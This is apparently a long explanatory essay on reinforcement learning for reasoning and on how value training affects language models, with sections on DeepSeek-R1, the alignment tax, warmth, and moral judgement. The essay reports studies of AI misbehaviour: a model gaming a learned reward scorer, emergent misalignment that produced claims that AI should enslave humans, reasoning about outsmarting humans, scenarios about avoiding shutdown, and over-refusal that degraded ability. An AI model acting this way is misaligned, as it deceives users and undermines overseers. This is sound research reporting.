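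The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Training made the model more likely to repeat attempts that earned more than the group's average, and less likely to repeat those that earned less. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format, so they differ only in the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 are correct, the average of this reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.6. If all 16 were correct, or all were wrong, none would differ from the average and the model would learn nothing from that problem.

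On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. The score reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts. The model also began to write much longer answers, in which words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. This stage of training included no examples of people checking their work, though the base model had already been trained on plenty of them.

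Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues started again from the base model to produce DeepSeek-R1, a model that people would want to use. They trained it first on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, then with rewards and more examples.

| Test | R1-Zero: rewards only | Human-style examples only | The same examples, then rewards | Finished R1 |
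|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

The model that began with human-style examples never caught up with R1-Zero on the olympiad or the science questions, which fits the suspicion that human ways of reasoning can hold a model back. But it did better at programming and much better at following instructions. The examples are also not the only difference between the columns, since the later stages included other rewards and data. Guo and colleagues attribute the low mathematics scores in the second column to the small number of examples.

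To stop the model from mixing languages, they added a reward equal to the proportion of its words that were in the right language. When they tested this reward on a smaller model, its mathematics stayed about the same and its programming became slightly worse. This is a small alignment tax, a loss of ability caused by training a model to behave as people want. Training the model to satisfy people's preference for a single language didn't help it find answers, but it made the reasoning easier for them to follow, a benefit that the tests don't measure.

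A more serious problem arose when a learned judgement replaced a check. Guo and colleagues used comparisons made by another DeepSeek model to train a separate network to score how helpful an answer was. When they trained a language model to earn high scores from this network, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The model had found answers that the network scored too highly. Guo and colleagues therefore used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage of training.

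### A model that sets its own problems

People still chose the problems for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model set its own problems. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself, given the other two. The computer checks the answer by running the code.

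The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for setting good ones. The second reward is 1 minus the proportion of attempts that succeed, or zero if every attempt fails. A problem that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts therefore earns 0.75, and one that it solves in 6 of 8 earns 0.25. This reward resembles curiosity, but it would not leave the model stuck in front of a television with random channels, because impossible problems earn nothing and the researchers excluded programs whose output changed from one run to the next.

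A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) improved its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people scored 48.6 per cent. Most of the first model's improvement was in mathematics, although it had practised only on code.

The reward for setting good problems contributed little. Without it, the average score of a similar model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The score fell further, to 43.8, when the model wrote new problems without seeing its earlier ones. Variety in the problems apparently mattered more than training the model to set ones that were hard enough.

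Unlike AlphaGo Zero, both this model and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had learned from human text before the experiments began. DeepSeek's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and electronic books, including much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues think this training allowed it to produce plausible solutions, which the rewards could then sort into good and bad. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Zhao and colleagues started with models that other companies had trained, and their method added 10.2 points to the 7-billion-parameter model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, but only 3.2 to one from Meta's Llama family. These experiments show that a model can do without human solutions late in its training, but they provide no evidence that it could learn to reason without any human material.

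A model trained this way may also keep attitudes from the texts it has read. The Llama version occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, such as a passage about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The reward depended only on code, so it did not encourage such reasoning. The passage is weak evidence that the model had this goal, since a model can repeat the language of science fiction without acting on it. But training on problems with checkable answers had not removed the language.

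### Choosing what to learn

A program that sets its own problems can waste time on dull ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that endlessly learns to arrange silverware in slightly new ways. Rewarding novelty or progress in learning wouldn't make it stop, because each arrangement is new and the robot can learn it. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had earlier invented the search for novelty that solved the mazes. They and their colleagues now argue that every simple formula for interestingness eventually rewards something trivial.

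Zhang and colleagues instead told a language model which tasks a learner could already do well and asked which others would be interesting to learn next. Such models are trained on a huge amount of writing about what people find interesting or boring.

The researchers tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. They chose 15 tasks from the game as interesting, then added 90 boring ones, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. The learner practised most on the tasks where its success rate was changing fastest, but if the language model classified a task as boring, the researchers multiplied that task's chance of selection by 0.001.

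Suppose the learner makes equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the others. If it chose tasks by progress alone, it would spend 15/105, or 14 per cent, of its practice on the interesting tasks. If the language model labels every task correctly, the proportion rises to 15/(15 + 90 × 0.001), or 99.4 per cent.

In Crafter and two other simulated worlds, learners with this guidance did better than learners that chose tasks at random or by progress alone. Part of this advantage came from the experiment's design, because Zhang and colleagues decided beforehand which tasks were interesting and the language model only had to match their choices. But the interesting tasks in Crafter also build on one another, since a player needs wood and simple tools to make better tools, so the tasks that people judged interesting were also useful.

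The learner was rewarded for completing whatever task it had, and its reward didn't depend on this judgement. The language model only had to predict what interests people, which it could do without having those interests itself.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to worlds that a language model writes in code. The model generates a task, then compares it with the most similar earlier ones to judge whether it is interestingly new. This check helps partly because models are often better at recognising good ideas than at producing them.

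### Scientific taste

Scientists also have to decide which problems are worth years of work. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas that could have a long-term impact. To teach it to a model, they made 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The model received both titles and abstracts, predicted which paper had more citations, and got a reward if it was right.

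Training improved a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, slightly better than OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 81.6. Each pair of papers was shown in both orders, and a model had to choose the right paper both times to be counted as correct, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in its training pairs.

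Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model wrote several follow-up ideas to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. When the researchers had the trained model's proposals compared with the original model's for likely impact, the trained model's did better, though this doesn't show that the ideas would work.

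Citations are also an imperfect measure of taste. They can depend on how fashionable a paper's topic is, so an important paper in an unpopular field may get few.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap when models had to propose research rather than compare finished papers. They collected more than 90,000 proposals from six language models in four research areas and compared them with what human researchers went on to do. The models reached about 26 per cent of the human level in matching the papers researchers cited, and 18 per cent in matching their ideas. The models chose the same broad tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete plans.

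AlphaGo Zero matched human moves less often than the network that imitated experts, yet it played better, so a low match with human choices is not necessarily a fault. Zhong and colleagues therefore also asked experts to review proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. This suggests that the unusual ideas were mostly weak, though the experts might have underrated some for being unfamiliar. In Go, such a disagreement can be settled by playing the game.

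Researchers don't all have the same taste. *TIGER* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate judge on each researcher's ratings of ideas, then trains a language model to produce ideas that judge scores highly. Another program rewrites every idea in neutral language before the judge scores it, which should make it harder for the model to raise its score through style.

### Checking answers and choosing problems

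These results suggest a distinction between solving problems whose answers a machine can check and choosing which problems to solve. When a computer can check answers easily and reliably, a machine can learn from its own attempts, and human examples may even hold it back. Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task whose results can be reliably checked. They are less confident about tasks such as writing, for which they had to rely on human examples. Human judgement helped more in deciding what was worth attempting, and models have only partly reproduced it. Deutsch thinks general intelligence begins with this choice, since he wants a machine to explain why it picked its problem.

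The evidence for this distinction comes from separate experiments that used different models and measures of success. No experiment removed human judgement from both kinds of task in the same system, so some of the contrast may come from differences in setup.

The boundary can also move. Tong and colleagues taught a model something about choosing problems by using a result that a computer could check, the number of citations. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes the main difficulty in this field as a lack of clear signals to learn from. If so, a machine might acquire good taste in research the way AlphaGo Zero acquired good judgement in Go, by following many choices through to their results. This would take far longer, because a line of research can take years to succeed or fail, while AlphaGo Zero, at about 0.4 seconds a move, could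 finish a 200-move game in about 80 seconds.

In most of the experiments where human judgement helped, people had also defined what counted as success. Zhang and colleagues chose the interesting tasks, scientists supplied the citations, and experts reviewed the proposals. A machine that wanted only to calculate pi would have no reason to care which research people find exciting, but it would still need to judge which ideas for faster computers were worth pursuing. It could learn a good deal about that from human engineers without sharing their other goals.

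## Experiments that train values into language models

Developers usually add human judgement to a model instead of removing it. They take a base model, which can only continue text, and train it to behave as people want. Comparing the model before and after this training shows how the training affected its abilities.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model given a question about headaches may answer it or write five more questions about headaches, because web pages often list several together. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer. The developer collects example conversations in which an assistant gives helpful replies and turns down harmful requests, and trains the model to predict those replies. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 2.15 million conversations of this kind, including 150,000 about safety.

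The developer then trains the model on preferences. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate network learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. A common formula for the chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a − b)</sup>)

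where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 73 per cent. If people actually choose A nine times out of ten, training widens the gap between the scores to about 2.2. The language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. Tice and colleagues used a shorter method called direct preference optimisation, which needs no scoring network. It takes pairs of answers, 270,000 in their case, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

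All these methods reward behaviour, so they would strengthen a comforting reply to a grieving user whether or not anything in the model resembled concern.

### Early findings on the alignment tax

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A drop from 60 to 57 is a tax of 3 points, and a rise from 60 to 62 is a gain of 2.

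*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this tax to Askell and colleagues in 2021. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred their trained model's answers to those of a much larger base model, but that the trained model did worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training greatly reduced the loss. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that small models lost ability from such training, while larger ones did as well as before or better.

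*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues that again found performance losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. According to the survey, the known remedies reduce these losses but still leave a slight one.

### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

The models of 2022 mostly answered at once. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write a long chain of thought, and safety training can interfere with that reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason. They used 1,000 harmful requests paired with suitable refusals and went through the examples five times.

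They did this with two sets of examples. In the first, which they wrote themselves, the model gives the same short thought every time and then refuses. In the second, sampled from a collection called SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before refusing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests, and the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

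| Model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Mathematics (MATH500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After it learned to reason | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

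Training on short refusals lowered the model's scores by 31 points on average, which left it worse at these tests than before it learned to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered them by 7 points but left the model much less safe than the short ones did. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for one and then the other.

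Their results for two other models weaken the evidence that learning to refuse makes a model worse at science. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point in science after training on the reasoned refusals, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO-32B lost 8 points in science even though it had not learned to refuse, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

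Huang and colleagues also asked s1.1-32B for a Spanish swear word, which it worked out after hundreds of words of reasoning. After training on the reasoned refusals, it still tried to answer but got the word wrong, so it had lost some skill without learning to refuse.

The short refusals may have done so much damage because they taught the model to stop thinking early, and competition mathematics problems need long reasoning. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples led to a better balance between safety and reasoning ability, so length alone is probably not the explanation. Huang and colleagues suspect that examples do less harm when they resemble what the model would have written anyway. That would fit the result for the model that lost only 1 point, which had learned to reason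 from DeepSeek-R1, because another DeepSeek-R1 model had written the SafeChain examples.

Researchers have since proposed gentler methods. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest of the network to refuse. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes another, which starts with examples of reasoning about safety, selects training problems of moderate difficulty, and then uses verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained its model on mathematics in a similar way.

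### Does kindness make a model less accurate?

Warmth is a broader value than refusing to help with a crime, and closer to what people usually mean by care for others. Companies want it in chatbots that people use for advice and companionship. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

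The warm models made more mistakes than the originals about facts, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and it was 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

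This looks more like a conflict between two values than between values and ability. A person comforting a friend may agree with something false and still be able to do arithmetic. To check whether fine-tuning itself had caused the mistakes, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold, direct style and trained two of the models on them. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

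Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tried a different control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected 15,870 conversations of the same kind and trained three models on the unchanged replies. Separately, they trained the same three models on warm versions of the replies. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, original tone | Llama-3.1-8B, warm | Qwen3-8B, original tone | Qwen3-8B, warm | DeepSeek-R1, original tone | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
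|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Factual recall | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |

Training without any added warmth often lowered test scores as much as training with it. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training conversations, which are long and chatty, and the tests, which mostly consist of single, precise questions. When they trained on 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as the tests, even uniformly warm replies lowered school mathematics scores by at most 4 points.

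The disagreement with Ibrahim and colleagues may come from the controls. Cold, concise replies suit a factual test better than chatty ones, so training on cold replies could hide some of the damage that fine-tuning causes. Their cold models were also larger, at 32 and 70 billion parameters, so fine-tuning may have damaged them less.

Warmth did have some effect of its own. Shi and colleagues also made a version of their 4,803 examples in which the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for distress. They tested whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The test has only 125 questions, but all three models scored worse with uniform warmth than with the varied tone, by 7 to 29 points.

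Simply instructing a model to be warm had inconsistent effects. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's factual recall from 73 to 62 per cent. It halved Llama's score in medical reasoning but raised its score in school mathematics from 39 to 65 per cent, probably because the detailed instructions also led it to reason more carefully.

### Putting the values in earlier

Fine-tuning changes a model that has already learned nearly everything it knows. Tice and colleagues instead added material to the text a model first learns from. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on the same web text. For one of them, about 1 per cent of the text consisted of invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI is tempted, for example to avoid being shut down, but does what its developers would want.

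They then gave each model situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended. The base model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the good examples chose it 9 per cent of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent respectively, so the trained model had not just memorised the answers. Choosing at random would produce a rate of 50 per cent, so the base model's score may show that it had little idea what to choose rather than that it had bad values.

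Both models then went through the fine-tuning and preference training described above. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the other did so 9 per cent of the time.

Adding the good examples slightly lowered the average score on seven tests of ability, from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47, depending on when the researchers added them. When they added the examples only in the last tenth of training, the average fell by 2 points, although the score for general knowledge fell by 6. Nobody knows how much of this was chance, because training each model was too expensive to repeat. A model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed also lost 1 point, so changing the mixture of text may itself lower scores.

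That model chose the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time, less often than the ordinary model but much more often than the model trained on good examples. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the wrong action and rejects it. Training on such examples seems to have improved behaviour more than leaving the subject out. Even a model trained on stories of AIs behaving badly behaved better than the ordinary model after the later training, perhaps because it had learned more about what to avoid.

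### What base models still do better

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) looked for tasks on which training for human preferences makes a model worse. They compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with four trained versions of it, one from Meta and three made with a public training recipe called Tulu.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the trained versions strongly favoured 7, as people do. When asked for ten such numbers in a row, they usually avoided repeating any. People also tend to think repeats look less random, but only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has no repeats. The base model came much closer to the pattern expected from random choice.

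Being predictable is a disadvantage in a game. Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. An opponent who knows this will always play paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter. West and Potts had each model play against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and picked the best reply. They also had each model play hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, where a perfectly random player would escape six times out of seven. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for models with 70 billion parameters.

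| Player | Rock, paper, scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's trained version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone did less damage than combining it with preference training. The trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie, another human habit. Here, a model that had picked up more human biases played worse, although Mitchell suspects that such biases are part of what makes us intelligent. A trained model with access to a computer could avoid the problem by running a random number generator, if it realised it needed one.

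West and Potts also held small poetry contests, in which people compared four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant. People's overall preferences followed pleasantness more closely than originality, so a developer who trains a model on such preferences will tend to get pleasant poems.

Base models are also better at predicting some human decisions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and trained models predicted more than 10,000 decisions people had made in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games. In games with several rounds, the base models beat their trained counterparts by nearly ten to one. The trained models were better at predicting choices between lotteries, behaviour in one-shot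 games, and the first round of the longer games.

Shapira and colleagues explain that trained models predict that people will do what theory recommends. These predictions work well before the players have a history. After a few rounds, people start to return favours and take revenge, and the base models, which learned from unfiltered accounts of human behaviour, predict this better. If social intelligence includes knowing how people really behave, training a model to meet people's approval can reduce its social intelligence.

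### How much of the cost comes from the values?

Much of the alignment tax, the ability a model loses when it is trained to be aligned, comes from the training method. Teaching s1.1-32B to refuse harmful requests lowered its score by 31 points with one method and 7 with another. One model lost ability without becoming safer. Models trained on ordinary conversations lost as much ability as models trained to be warm.

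Some losses in performance come from what the model learns. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock will fail a test question about picking locks, however carefully its developer trained it. A model that has learned to avoid upsetting people will sometimes avoid telling them the truth. If people prefer pleasant poems, any method that trains a model to satisfy them will push it towards writing pleasant ones. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language also had this effect, making a small model slightly worse at programming.

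These drawbacks might shrink if the model learned when a value applies. A model can be kind without being predictable at hide-and-seek or softening the answer to a sum. The varied tone that Shi and colleagues used is a modest example of this, though it also lowered Llama's programming score by 11 points.

None of these experiments found that values made a model much better at reasoning. They can't rule out Mitchell's view that general intelligence needs values in order to develop, because every model had learned from human writing before fine-tuning.

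### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change values that nobody meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with code that has security holes and doesn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of AI. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans.

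The code itself was apparently not the cause. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not become malicious in this way. Both sets of examples taught the same skill, but only the original set showed an assistant deceiving the user.

A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing which traits go together. Someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is probably unkind in other ways, so training the model to act like such a person in one respect may make it act like one in others. If so, a language model's values are linked, and a developer may be unable to change one without changing others.

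This result doesn't link values to ability, because the altered model could still write programs and hold a conversation. A small amount of training had made its behaviour much worse but left its skills roughly the same, as Bostrom would expect. Heylighen could answer that the model had learned how bad people behave from the texts it was trained on. If so, later training still helps to determine which of the characters in those texts the model will resemble.

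Tice and colleagues tested whether their good examples would protect a model from this effect, and found that they did not.

### Do abler models have more consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single ranking could account for the answers. No ranking can account for the choices of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. A single ranking fitted the answers better in more capable models. Some of the rankings were unpleasant, such as those that valued some people's lives above others'. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems of their own as they grow.

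Critics object that such answers shift with the wording of the question, the order of the options and the form in which the model has to reply. A preference isn't lasting if it disappears when someone writes "Response" instead of "Answer". Researchers are familiar with this problem. Tice and colleagues asked each of their questions in eight ways, using four wordings and both orders of the options, to keep these effects from distorting their results.

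Larger models might be more consistent simply because they understand the options better and are less likely to confuse them. They would probably also be more consistent about which of two cities is further north, a question that doesn't involve values. To show that a model has values of its own, researchers would have to find the same ranking across different wordings, and also when the model acts instead of answering a questionnaire.

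### Wrong goals or random mistakes?

The story of the paperclip-maker assumes that an intelligent machine will pursue its goal steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether abler models fail because they consistently aim at the wrong thing or because they behave erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

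error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 10, a model that always says 12 has an average squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an error of 4, all from variance. A model that alternates between 10 and 14 has an error of 8, half from bias and half from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It would be 0, 1 and 0.5 for these three models. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

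The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to survive.

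As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The result on easy questions fits that of Mazeika and colleagues, since choosing between two short descriptions is an easy task. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

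Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. If a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 2, and a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, the larger model's error-incoherence is twice as high (50% rather than 25%) even though it behaves less erratically. Averaging several answers also reduces variance, but a machine acting in the world usually can't undo an action and try again.

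Most of the tests had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had aimed at roughly the right goal. Such tests can't show much about a machine that has learned a wrong goal. The researchers accept that if developers specified a goal badly, bias would come to dominate the models' errors as they improved, because a more capable model would pursue the bad goal more accurately.

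### Are abler models more moral?

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot save everyone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 language models and model settings, with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, on thousands of such dilemmas.

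For each of nine factors, such as whether the victims are young or old, human or animal, he calculated how much it changed a model's choices on average. He then measured the distance between the model's nine numbers and those for people. Suppose there were only two factors, species and the number of lives, with effects of 0.6 and 0.4 for people and 0.9 and 0.8 for a model. The differences would be 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

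Larger models' preferences were closer to people's. The distance shrank by about 21 per cent for every tenfold increase in size, so a model with 1,000 billion parameters would be about half as far from human preferences as one with 1 billion. Size accounts for about half the variation in distance between models. Models that reason at length were closer still, and the difference was largest among small models. Takemoto's earlier study with Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), found the same tendency in a smaller set of models.

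A model that closely matches human preferences is not necessarily good. The nine factors include social status and physical fitness, so a model that matched people exactly would also copy any tendency to save fit people before fat people. Most participants were from Western countries.

The correlation may arise because larger models absorb more of human morality from human writing, as they absorb more of everything else. Takemoto leans towards this explanation, which fits Heylighen's view. Alternatively, developers may put more work into training their most capable models to behave well. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett attribute the correlation largely to this training. They say that a highly capable model without it does not show the same moral alignment, but they did not test this.

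Takemoto's data partly support each side. The trend appears within families of models from the same developer, who probably trains the small and large ones in similar ways. Release date made no difference once he had allowed for size, although developers presumably get better at safety training with practice. But 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, which is a short time for improvement to show, and a company might still take more care over its largest model than its smallest. Takemoto also chose trained models over base models wherever he could, because base models often answer conversational questions unreliably. His results therefore mix the effects of text and training.

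To separate the effects of text and preference training, a researcher could take base models of many sizes that had learned from the same text, give each the same preference training, and measure how far their judgements were from people's before and after. If the larger base models were already closer to people, the text would explain the trend. If the trend appeared only after preference training, or only when developers spent more on that training for larger models, the training would explain it. Base models give unreliable replies, but a researcher could instead compare the probabilities they assign to the two options in a dilemma. West and Potts used next-word probabilities in this way to work out their models' moves.

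Even a clear trend among base models would not show whether they share human values or only predict them. Researchers would also have to test whether a model that gives humane answers about imaginary cars acts humanely when a person is in the way of its task.

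## What systems in use have done, and what people infer from intelligence

In 2026, the strongest AI systems worked for hours or days at a time on mathematics, programming and tests of computer security. This work shows how they behave on long tasks with real results, which a questionnaire about hypothetical scenarios involving cars cannot show.

### Results in mathematics

The clearest successes were in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. On average, each result took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

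Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The table lists OpenAI's main claims of 2026 and how far they have been checked. The first two rows are based on noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the third and fifth on Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and the fourth on Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

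| Announced | Claim | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart | Outside mathematicians checked it |
| August | Ten results on long-standing problems | Lean proof for each |
| September | Solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about equations for moving fluids | Lean proof, which differs from the written one |
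| 6 October | 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results |
| 26 October | Proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, and disproof of a standard assumption about how fast algorithms can be | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |

The results without Lean proofs are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after publishing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial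 College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from accepted rules, but a person still has to judge whether it is the statement mathematicians wanted proved. In October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The group of physicists reviewing the proof later released the proof's Lean code. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the rules of the million-dollar prize for this problem explicitly exclude. If he is right, the proof could be free of errors and still not solve the prize problem.

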